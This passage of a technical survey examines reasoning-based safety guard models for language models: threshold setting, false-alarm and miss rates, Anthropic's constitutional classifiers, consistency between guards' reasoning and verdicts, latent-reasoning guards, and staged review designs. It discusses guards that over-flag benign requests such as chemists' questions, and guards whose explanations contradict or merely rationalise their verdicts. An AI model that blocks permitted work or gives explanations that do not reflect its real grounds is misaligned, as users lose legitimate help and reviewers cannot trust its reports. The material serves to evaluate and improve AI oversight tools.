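| Mode | Accuracy at the default threshold | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 74.6 | 31.1 |
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 21.9 |
| Average of both scores | 77.9 | 30.6 |

Averaging the two modes' scores kept the accuracy of reasoning first and nearly all the recall of answering immediately. But an operator who needs few false alarms would get the same recall from immediate answers, without waiting for the guard to write its reasoning. The researchers don't report this test for the trained guard, where the gap between the modes was largest and the weak reasoning scores might lower the average.

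**Asking for certainty.** Another remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a certain percentage sure. On ToxicChat, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit. For K2-Think, another reasoning model, recall rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. Such instructions are easy to try and seem to make reasoning models less likely to flag doubtful texts. But across the tests, the models still did better without reasoning.

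One-sided reasoning might be the problem, so the researchers also asked an untuned Llama model to list reasons for both labels before choosing one. On the Aegis test set, this raised recall at 1% false positives from 15.9% to about 21%, whichever side came first, but recall was 44.0% without any reasoning. ARBITER might do better because it trains a guard to argue both sides rather than only prompting it to, but its reported error rates come from a single threshold.

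**Stated confidence.** Asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 works badly at strict false-positive limits, though some operators may consider it because their models don't reveal word probabilities. The table gives QwQ-32B's average recall on the safety tests at 1% false positives.

| Source of the score | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
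| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

With stated confidence, recall was zero on several test sets. Stated confidence and the model's probabilities rank texts in a broadly similar order, but a model tends to repeat a few round numbers when it states its confidence. If its top stated confidence is 95 and it gives that number to 3% of benign texts, the operator can flag all of them or none, so no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reasoning helped a little, perhaps because it made the stated numbers more varied. An operator who wants control over false alarms is better off with a guard that reveals its probabilities.

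One remedy, which the paper does not test, is to have the guard generate several pieces of reasoning for each text and average the scores. If only some of the reasoning ended at "safe", the average would reflect uncertainty that a single score does not show. If the reasoning were the same every time, the average would change little, despite using several times the compute. Na's majority vote changed only about 5% of verdicts, so averaging is fairly likely to make little difference for many texts.

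### A middle label

A guard can also offer a choice of strictness through a third label, such as "Needs Caution", which Aegis-Guard's permissive and defensive versions treat differently. In the filtering experiment by Rao and colleagues, switching from permissive to defensive stopped another 20.3% of disguised harmful prompts and refused another 12.4% of benign ones. On the traffic in the million-request example, the switch would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 122 times as bad as a false alarm. The benign prompts in the filtering experiment were also disguised, so the real figure would probably be lower.

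The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team that label each text safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the rules of the service. A recipe for cannabis brownies might be an example, since the drug is legal in some places. The operator can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

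Few of the team's 1.19 million training examples were clearly controversial, so it used disagreement between models to find more:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train guards on the first half with different shares of safe and unsafe examples, so that some become strict and others loose.
3. Have these guards label the second half, and mark a text controversial if the strict and loose verdicts differ.
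4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger Qwen model then helped to correct labelling mistakes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about the second step, which could mislead anyone who copies the method. It first reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard more permissive, then describes the strict guard as the one trained with extra safe examples. The first account is more plausible, since a model trained on more safe examples will usually predict "safe" more often.

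The scores show how much the choice of mode matters. These are F1 scores on English prompts for the guard with 8 billion parameters:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average of the column | 86.2 | 86.3 |

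The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 by taking the better mode for each test set, but an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the answers. With either mode fixed, the average is below the 87.0 listed in the same table for PolyGuard, a rival guard. The modes score differently on ToxicChat and Aegis partly because the two sets have different standards for what counts as unsafe.

Because two of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, their F1 scores can be converted into counts of missed harms. On SimpleSafetyTests, strict mode missed about one of the 100 prompts and loose mode about five. On HarmBench, strict mode missed none of the 239 prompts and loose mode about seven. The number of false alarms that loose mode avoids is harder to calculate, because the F1 scores on the other sets reflect both kinds of error.

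A third label gives the operator two settings, whereas a score allows any number. The label also differs from a score in what it measures, since a guard can label a text controversial with high confidence, while a score near 0.5 may only mean that the text is hard to understand. The label is most useful when one guard serves several products with different rules.

The operator can also treat the middle cases as a group of their own and send them to a person. If a review costs r and always gives the right answer, the cost rule has two thresholds:

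> pass the text if p < r / c_FN
>
> block the text if p > 1 − r / c_FP
>
> otherwise, review it

If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 20 and a review 0.2, the operator should pass texts whose probability of harm is below 0.01, block those above 0.8 and review the rest. Most reasoning guards give few scores between the extremes, so few texts, and few of the guards' mistakes, would be reviewed.

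### Rates in deployed systems

Developers seldom publish false positive rates for deployed guards, because someone would have to label a large sample of traffic by hand. They more often report the share of traffic that a guard flags. If harmful requests are rare, this share is roughly an upper bound on the false positive rate, since some of the flags may be correct.

For the first version of its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic set limits on false alarms and searched for the best thresholds within them. As *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, the company tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output guards and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks. The limits were:

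- at most 5% false positives on single requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations;
- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than an unguarded assistant on longer WildChat conversations;
- at most 5 percentage points more on OR-Bench.

The 0.38% increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

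*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the successor flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers recorded verdicts on live traffic without blocking anything. At that rate, they would flag about 500 of a million requests, while the reasoning guard at its default threshold would flag about 156,000 in the earlier example. But Anthropic's classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the reasoning guard looks for every kind of harm in its training data.

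The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the new design achieved. The first figure is a share of conversations, while the second is a share of queries. The older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it with newer thresholds, so stricter thresholds probably explain a large part of the change. Two intermediate designs flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final one.

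Anthropic set the thresholds for the rebuilt system and the first intermediate design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The share they flagged in production traffic was lower, by a quarter for one and by more than half for the other. A threshold set on a public dataset can therefore be a fair starting point, but the operator has to measure the rate again on its own traffic.

The final system applies two thresholds in sequence. A small classifier that reads the assistant's internal numbers checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger guard. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only causes a second check. The system then flags traffic only if the combined score from both stages exceeds a much stricter threshold.

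An average false alarm rate over all traffic can hide a high rate for one group of users. Anthropic compared its small classifier with separate guards after setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the small classifier flagged more benign scientific requests than they did. One guard could interrupt a chemist much more often than another with the same overall rate. Operators should therefore check false alarms separately for groups whose ordinary work resembles the harm the guard is meant to detect.

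## Checking that the explanation supports the verdict

Error rates measure only a guard's verdicts. A team that wants to show the explanations to reviewers or users has three separate questions to answer:

- Is the verdict right?
- Does the explanation follow from the policy and the text?
- Does the verdict follow from the explanation?

The table gives four invented outputs for the question about a forgetful grandmother's sleeping pills. The question is safe because the self-harm clause covers only help for people who want to hurt themselves.

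| Explanation | Verdict | Verdict right? | Explanation follows from policy? | Verdict follows from explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants to prevent an accidental second dose, which the self-harm clause doesn't cover. | safe | yes | yes | yes |
| The same | unsafe | no | yes | no |
| The self-harm clause forbids any question about a dangerous dose. | unsafe | no | no | yes |
| The same | safe | yes | no | no |

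An accuracy test would count the last output as correct, even though the guard misread the policy and then contradicted itself. Both "unsafe" outputs are false alarms, but only one comes from misreading the policy.

### How ConsisGuard trains for consistency

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) study guards whose verdicts don't match their reasoning, a failure they call the deliberation-to-enforcement gap. In under-enforcement, the guard writes that a text is harmful and then labels it "safe". In over-enforcement, it labels a text "unsafe" although its reasoning gives no policy grounds for that label.

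If the reasoning is right, under-enforcement causes a missed harm and over-enforcement causes a false alarm. If the reasoning is wrong, a verdict that contradicts it can still be correct, as in the last row of the table, so removing contradictions doesn't always remove errors.

Both failures occurred in a guard trained on ordinary reasoning data. They became rarer when the researchers filtered that data, and rarer still with their full method. The paper reports their rates only in a chart.

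To measure the gap, a judge model scores each output from 1 to 10 on whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly (policy grounding) and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning (decision entailment). The overall score is a weighted average:

> consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

In the first of two training stages, DeepSeek-R1 receives a policy with 25 risk categories, a text from GuardReasoner's training data and the correct label, and writes the reasoning. The researchers discard examples with low consistency scores and train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the rest. Removing the grounding score from the filter lowered the larger model's average F1 by about 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the entailment score. Checking how the reasoning uses the policy may have mattered more because DeepSeek-R1 already has the label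 and will usually reach it.

The second stage works on the model's internal numbers. The researchers use causal tracing to find the attention heads (parts of the model that carry information between words) that matter most for writing the reasoning, and those that matter most for the verdict. They add up each group's average activity to get two vectors, v_R for the reasoning and v_Y for the verdict. Examples with high consistency scores supply the reference values, marked with a star:

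> coupling loss = |v_R − v_R*|² + |v_Y − v_Y*|² + η × |(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)|²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference, and the third penalises changes in the relation between them. Training adds these terms to the ordinary loss, along with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage guard.

| Version with 7 billion parameters | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, answers |
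|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 69.9 | 68.1 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the first stage | 75.9 | 77.9 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the second stage | 81.1 | 80.8 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Both stages | 81.6 | 81.7 | 9.39 | 9.41 |

The version without the first stage was at least as consistent as the version without the second, but its F1 was three to five points lower. Replacing the second stage with Direct Preference Optimization gave higher consistency than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts) but lower F1. A guard's verdicts can evidently become more consistent with its reasoning without the guard getting better at detecting harm.

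The consistency scores are weak evidence. The same kind of score was used to select the training data, so some improvement was to be expected. The base model's score on prompts is 8.02 in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, a larger difference than the second stage made. The average can also be high despite serious failures. A guard that scored 1 on 3% of its outputs and 9.7 on the others would still average about 9.4. Wang, Chu and colleagues themselves call for broader human checks.

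The judge's instructions may also lead the guard to raise more false alarms. They require at least one explicit chain of evidence for a "harmful" verdict, but an "unharmful" verdict needs reasoning that rules out every possible harm. A filter with this rule could discard more of the explanations for benign texts.

The paper reports F1 but not separate error rates. The number of missed harms can still be calculated from the F1 scores on HarmBench, because all of its prompts are harmful. Of 239 prompts, the larger ConsisGuard missed about 19, compared with 25 without the second stage and 36 for the largest GuardReasoner. None of the test sets allows the same calculation for false alarms.

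### Explanations that come after the verdict

A guard writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't have guided it. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes guards that work in this order. The first token gives the verdict, its probability gives the confidence, and the guard writes an explanation only on request. The paper claims that these explanations expose the model's internal reasoning. They may draw on the same internal numbers as the verdict, but they could equally be defences of a label that the guard chose for other reasons. The fare-evasion example showed that models can write defences of poor labels too.

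Even if it did not cause the verdict, such a critique is still useful when people treat it as a claim to check. A reviewer who reads that a text breaks the self-harm clause because the user "wants to take more pills" can look for that wish in the text. In an appeal, a user can dispute a stated reason more easily than a bare label. The operator can sort overturned verdicts by the clause their critiques cite. If reviewers keep overturning flags under one clause, its wording may be too broad.

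Writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it guides the verdict either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had a guard that judges text and images write its reasoning five times for each input. Two independent pieces of reasoning led to different verdicts for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images, compared with the 5% of verdicts that changed in the earlier test of a text guard. Longer reasoning was no more likely to end in a correct verdict. As in the earlier test, the guard may write similar reasoning each time, so a team needs to interfere with the reasoning directly to find out whether it guides the verdict.

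### Checks a team can run

Counting contradictions between explanations and verdicts takes the least work. A person or a different model reads the explanation without seeing the verdict and guesses the label, and the team compares that guess with the guard's verdict. The team should count under-enforcement and over-enforcement separately and record how many of the contradictory verdicts were wrong. If most were wrong, the operator can send contradictory outputs to a reviewer. In ConsisGuard's tests, F1 was lower on groups of texts with lower consistency, although difficult texts could have lowered both.

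Another check is to remove the reasoning by making a reasoning-first guard answer immediately. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to skip reasoning on easy examples, offers a useful way to sort the results. Reasoning may correct a wrong verdict, reverse a right one, or be unnecessary because the verdict was right either way. Its training reward is +1.5 for a correction and −1.25 for a reversal. A team should also count these outcomes separately for benign and harmful texts, because a correction removes a false alarm on a benign text and a missed harm on a harmful one.

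The team can also replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite label. If the verdict changes, it depends on the reasoning, and if it doesn't, the reasoning probably has little influence. A guard whose verdict changes with any inserted argument isn't necessarily better, because bad reasoning of its own will also lead it to the wrong verdict.

If a guard writes its label before its critique, deleting the critique can't change the label, so the team needs a different check. They can force the guard to start with the wrong label and then read the critique it writes. If its critiques are as convincing for the wrong label as for the right one, they give a reviewer little help in telling which is right.

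Changing the decisive fact in the input tests whether the explanation supports the verdict, whichever the guard writes first. If the user asks how to give the grandmother her pills without her noticing, both the verdict and the explanation should change. If the user asks about a grandfather instead, neither should. If only the explanation changes, the guard has detected the new fact but not used it in the verdict. If only the verdict changes, the explanation doesn't give the reason for it. The team needs pairs that turn benign requests into harmful ones and pairs that do the reverse, because an unchanged verdict is a missed harm in the first case and a false alarm in the second.

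A test can change the policy instead of the text. For YuFeng-XGuard's training data, a larger model adds a risk category to the policy or widens an existing one, so the right label for the same text may change. Testing a guard with such changes shows whether it applies the rules in its input or repeats a judgement it learned in training.

People should also grade a sample of critiques without seeing the guard's label. They should label each text themselves before reading its critique. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews earlier experiments, warns that explanations can anchor people who haven't yet formed a judgement. The graders then read the critique, with any statement of the verdict removed, and check whether the facts it mentions are in the text, whether the clause it cites applies and which label it supports. Using at least two graders shows how much the grades depend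 on who gives them.

### Whether explanations help human reviewers

No published study appears to have tested whether a trained guard's own critiques help human moderators find its mistakes or lead them to trust wrong verdicts. Experiments with other kinds of explanations have found evidence of both effects.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the most reassuring result, from 25 experienced Snapchat moderators who each judged 2,400 posts. Some posts came with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and others had tags marking the target and the abusive words. The rule had no effect on speed, while the tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either case, even on harmless posts and on posts with deliberately wrong explanations. The explanations came from a labelled dataset because existing models made too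 many mistakes, so the study shows how moderators might use mostly correct explanations.

Crowdworkers were easier to mislead. In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 of them judged 30 posts, including subtly toxic ones. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 points, but GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points. Just 60% of the model's explanations for these posts were correct. When the model wrongly explained one toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of the workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

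Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, found that explanations could lead readers to judge harmless tweets hateful or hateful tweets harmless. They had 2,400 people rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Explanations for calling a tweet hateful raised the average rating of harmless tweets from 3.16 to 3.64, and explanations for calling a tweet not hateful lowered the average rating of hateful tweets from 3.96 to 3.57. The paper reports that explanations led readers to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. That figure probably overstates the effect, because different people rated the tweets with and without explanations, and some would have disagreed anyway. Showing both explanations left the average ratings almost unchanged.

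Arguments for both sides also helped people resist wrong advice in a more recent experiment. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social network. The table shows how often participants with AI help chose the correct legal category.

| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
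| Arguments for and against several categories | 82.0% | 74.0% |

By these figures, arguments for and against give better results unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Guards often fall below that level on the texts they flag, because most flags are false alarms when harmful requests are rare. ARBITER already writes a case for each label, so an operator could show reviewers both. The comparison is only a guide, though, because the participants chose between legal categories for illegal posts rather than deciding whether a text was safe.

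Studies outside moderation also found both benefits and risks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. Even with explanations, people corrected only 47.5% of the AI's mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw such explanations relied on the AI more than those who had only the source document.

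*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones, but that visible inconsistencies could reduce reliance on the wrong ones. Training like ConsisGuard's could therefore have a drawback, because if the guard stops contradicting itself but still makes mistakes, reviewers lose one of the signs that something is wrong. Critiques that pair a policy clause with a quotation might make up for this, because *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made the mistake easier to see.

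An operator can test this on its own reviewers by randomly assigning them to see the verdict alone, the verdict with its critique, or an argument for each label. The queue should contain texts whose correct labels the operator already knows, including some that the guard misjudged. It should also contain texts that the guard passed as safe, because reviewers who see only flagged texts can correct false alarms but can't find missed harms.

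## Keeping the cost of explanations down

A guard reads all the tokens of a request in a single pass, but it writes one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. The time for one request is therefore roughly:

> time = time to read the input + tokens written × time per token

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* reports timings on one H100 graphics processor. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner wrote an average of 289 tokens and took 4.4 seconds per request. Llama Guard 3, which has the same number of parameters, wrote about four tokens and took 0.11 seconds. These figures imply that the models take about 15 milliseconds to write each token and 55 to read the request, so GuardReasoner spends nearly all of its time writing.

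Processing many requests together takes less time per request, because each pass through the model produces a token for every request in the batch. Sreedhar and colleagues timed their guards on batched requests using eight A100 processors. Label-only guards averaged 0.019 seconds per request. Full reasoning added 170.7% to that time, and one sentence of reasoning added 34.9%.

These averages determine what the operator pays, but a user may wait much longer. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds for a single request. In batches of 50, it used 0.66 seconds of machine time per request, but each batch took about 33 seconds.

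### Shorter reasoning

The table combines Nvidia's timings with the F1 scores of its Llama guards.

| Training | Time per request | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.019 s | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 0.026 s | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full reasoning | 0.051 s | 0.841 | 0.878 |

On standard tests, a one-sentence explanation worked as well as the full reasoning and took half the time. On custom policies, it kept only about a quarter of the full reasoning's gain over labels alone. The whole loss came from CoSApien, where F1 fell from 0.882 to 0.837. One sentence may be too short to mention the exceptions in CoSApien's policies, and leaving them out would cause false alarms.

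The loss may be avoidable. When Sreedhar and colleagues added their 1,080 conversations about permitted subjects to the training data, the one-sentence guard scored 0.876 on custom policies, almost as high as the full-reasoning guard trained without them. With Gemma as the base model, one sentence scored slightly higher than full reasoning (0.840 against 0.834), although the paper's text describes a small drop.

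An operator can also avoid the delay by stopping generation after the label, if the critique comes second, or by turning off reasoning in a guard trained to work with or without it.

### Replacing written steps with hidden states

Normally, a language model uses its internal numbers for a token, called the hidden state, to choose a word and then takes that word as its next input. In latent reasoning, the hidden state itself becomes the next input.

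CoLaGuard, the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, learns to do this gradually:

1. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learns to write GuardReasoner's reasoning and then the labels, in three passes through the data.
2. Training replaces the first written step with a latent one and makes another pass.
3. It repeats this until six latent steps have replaced the first six written ones, which covers all the reasoning in about 80% of the examples.
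4. A final pass removes any written reasoning that remains.

The latent steps have no target text, so training improves them only through the later reasoning and labels they help predict. Because the model originally learned to read words, the developers also mix each hidden state with a weighted average of the likely next words. Without this mixing, average F1 was 81.8 instead of 83.8.

CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per request, 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner, and their average F1 scores were nearly identical (83.78 against 83.77). Each latent step took about 18 milliseconds, slightly longer than generating a written token, so CoLaGuard is faster because it uses only six of them.

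It is less clear that the latent steps are necessary. When the developers removed all six from the finished guard, F1 fell to 80.9, but this guard had learned to rely on them. The paper doesn't compare it with a guard trained on the same data to give labels immediately. In Na's smaller experiment on that data, such a guard did as well as one that wrote out its reasoning.

Although the averages are equal, the two models' scores differ on individual tests. CoLaGuard's F1 on HarmBench implies that it missed about 29 of the 239 harmful prompts, compared with 36 for GuardReasoner. On ToxicChat, however, its F1 was 3.5 points lower than GuardReasoner's. The paper gives no false positive rates, so we can't tell whether CoLaGuard raises more false alarms. CoLaGuard also produces no explanation for a reviewer to check, and its developers warn that this may make biases learned from the teacher harder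 to detect.

### Rebuilding an explanation on request

LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, can turn its latent reasoning back into text. It appends 32 special tokens to each request and processes them all in the same pass as the request, rather than calculating the latent steps one after another. Eight tokens represent the case that the request is safe, eight the case that it is unsafe, and 16 the comparison between the two.

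The original Llama weights stay fixed during training. The developers add two small sets of weights, called adapters, one for the verdict and one for the explanation. They train both adapters and the special tokens together, with a loss that has three parts:

- The first part pulls the latent reasoning towards ARBITER's hidden states for each stage, and the label probabilities towards ARBITER's.
- The second rewards the correct verdict and the correct marking of harmful words.
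- The third rewards the explanation adapter for reproducing the text of ARBITER's reasoning.

In use, the explanation adapter runs only when someone asks for the reasoning. These are the times per request on one H100:

| Guard and output | One request at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, reasoning and full answer | 9,821 ms | 664 ms |
| LR-Guard, verdict only | 70 ms | 25 ms |
| LR-Guard, full answer with marked words | 505 ms | 61 ms |
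| LR-Guard, full answer and rebuilt reasoning | 2,800 ms | 145 ms |

LR-Guard produced the full answer 19.4 times faster than ARBITER with single requests and 10.9 times faster with batches of 50. An operator who needs only the verdict can save most of the remaining time, because writing the marked words and formatting takes much longer than the latent reasoning.

LR-Guard's F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine comparisons, and 0.2 points higher on average across all nine. But the balance between false alarms and missed harms changed. The next table gives the error rates as percentages, averaged over Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. LR-Guard's rates come from one training run.

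| Trained on | False alarms, ARBITER | False alarms, LR-Guard | Missed harms, ARBITER | Missed harms, LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 16.6 | 17.2 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| ToxicChat | 7.2 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 26.6 |

The version trained on Aegis 2.0 became more cautious, while the one trained on ToxicChat became more permissive. An operator who replaces a reasoning guard with a faster copy should therefore set the threshold again, even if the F1 scores match.

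The rebuilt explanations need checking too. One annotator compared 100 of them with ARBITER's originals and found that 72 kept the meaning of all three parts. In 15 of the 100, the rebuilt comparison disagreed with LR-Guard's verdict. Even a perfect reconstruction would only show what ARBITER would have written, which may not be why LR-Guard reached its verdict. However, the latent tokens seem to affect the verdict. When the researchers replaced the tokens' hidden states with those from a request with the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct label.

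### A quick verdict for every input

A staged design gives every input a quick verdict and spends more time only on uncertain or disputed ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* does this with one model, which gives its verdict as a single token, either "safe" or one of 28 harm categories, with an optional explanation. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed the 8-billion-parameter version at 51 milliseconds for a single request on an A100. WildGuard, which is slightly smaller but writes three short answers, took 744 milliseconds.

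Suppose that 5% of inputs go on to the second stage and that Nvidia's timings apply. If the guard continues from what it has already read, each of these inputs takes an extra 0.032 seconds:

> average time = 0.019 + 0.05 × 0.032 = 0.0206 seconds

A staged design takes 8.5% more time on average than giving labels alone. If a second guard has to read the input again, it adds 0.051 seconds to each request it handles, and the average is 13.5% higher than for labels alone. For a million requests, labels alone take about 5.3 hours of machine time, the staged designs take 5.7 or 6.0 hours, and full reasoning on every request takes 14.3 hours.

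XGuard writes its explanation after the label, so the explanation can't correct the verdict. When its developers put the explanation first, without reinforcement learning, F1 fell from 80.6 to 78.3 on responses and barely changed on prompts. Sending uncertain texts back to the same model for a second verdict would therefore probably not help much. It would be better to show the explanation to a person who makes the final decision.

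A second guard can change verdicts, but only on the inputs it receives. In this invented example, 5,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the first guard sends 5% of all requests to the second:

| First guard's verdict | Requests | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 10,000 | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| Uncertain | 50,000 | 500 | 49,500 |
| Confidently safe | 940,000 | 1,000 | 939,000 |

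Even if the second guard made no mistakes, the system would miss 1,000 harmful requests, which limits its recall to 80%, and raise 6,500 false alarms. The missed requests are likely to include well-disguised ones and kinds of harm that the first guard never learned to recognise. Sending only disputed verdicts to the second stage would leave more harmful requests undetected, because users appeal when a guard blocks them but have no reason to report a harmful request that it allowed.

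XGuard's standard decision rule can add to these misses. It flags a text only if the most likely category is a harmful one and that category's probability reaches its threshold. Suppose it gives "safe" a probability of 0.4 and three harm categories 0.2 each. The total probability of harm is 0.6, but the text passes as safe. An operator can avoid this by adding up the harm probabilities before deciding which texts need further review.

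Five percent of cases may also be too few to send to the second stage. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, tested sending every case with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. That was 15% of cases, and the first stage was right on 99.6% of the rest. Widening the range to 0.1 to 0.9 sent 40% of cases and left no errors among the others. But if only 0.5% of requests were harmful, a first stage with 99.6% accuracy could still miss most of the harmful ones.

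*CT0* also gives a formula for when two separate stages save money. They cost less than full reasoning on everything if the share of inputs sent on is below:

> 1 − cost of first stage / cost of second stage

With Nvidia's timings, the limit is about 63%, so an operator can send far more than 5% of cases to the second stage. However, the second stage has to do better than the first on those cases. In *CT0*, the first stage was nearly perfect at detecting refusals, and adding the second stage lowered the score by 14.2 points.

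The range of scores to send on also depends on calibration, which *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) says earlier staged guards rarely addressed. If the first guard gives many harmful texts a score of 0.05, a range that starts at 0.3 will miss them all. The operator can lower the start of the range and send on a random sample of the texts that the first guard passed. In the invented example, only one in 940 of the passed texts is harmful, so finding ten would take a sample of about 9,400.

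### What a policy change costs

The easiest way to change the policy is to set a new threshold. XGuard has a separate threshold for each harm category, so an operator can be stricter about weapons without flagging more medical advice.

If the definition of harm changes, the operator can add the new or revised category to the input of XGuard's 8-billion-parameter version without retraining it. When its developers tested it on new rules for an online shop, it caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. After they widened or narrowed existing categories, it caught 89% of violations, but about a third of its flags were false alarms.

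Some guards don't follow the policy they are given closely. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made the texts safe. DynaGuard, a guard built for custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" for only 36% of these texts. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so for 64% without reasoning and 82% with it. Every unchanged verdict is a false alarm under the new policy. An operator can run this test before relying on a new policy. The test requires no new labels, since deleting the only rule that a text breaks makes the text safe.

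Li and colleagues built a guard that uses ten latent tokens and then writes only its verdict and the number of any rule the text breaks. It was about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. A rule number takes only a few tokens to write and lets a reviewer see which rule to check, though it isn't a full explanation.

If a label-only guard is trained for a fixed policy and that policy changes, people have to review the affected examples and correct their labels before retraining the guard. A guard trained on critiques needs the same new labels, plus new critiques for those examples. Critiques can also become outdated even when the labels stay the same. For example, if an operator splits "criminal planning" into burglary and fraud, the affected texts are still unsafe, but their critiques refer to a category that no longer exists.

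Rewriting the critiques needn't be expensive. Nvidia's guard did as well on standard tests when trained on 5,000 examples as on the full set. At 300 tokens each, 5,000 critiques come to 1.5 million tokens, which a guard that reasons at the same length writes in 5,000 requests. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is about 84 times the size of the guard, so its tokens cost more. Even if the cost rose in proportion to size, the critiques would cost less than half a day of the guard's reasoning at a service with a million requests a day. One-sentence critiques wouldn't reduce this cost, because Nvidia's teacher wrote the long versions first and then shortened them. People would also need time to check the new critiques.

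Retraining takes more computation with latent reasoning. CoLaGuard's full procedure takes ten passes through the data, compared with three for the written-reasoning model it starts from. LR-Guard learns from an already trained ARBITER, so developers adapting LR-Guard to a new policy would first have to retrain ARBITER under that policy.
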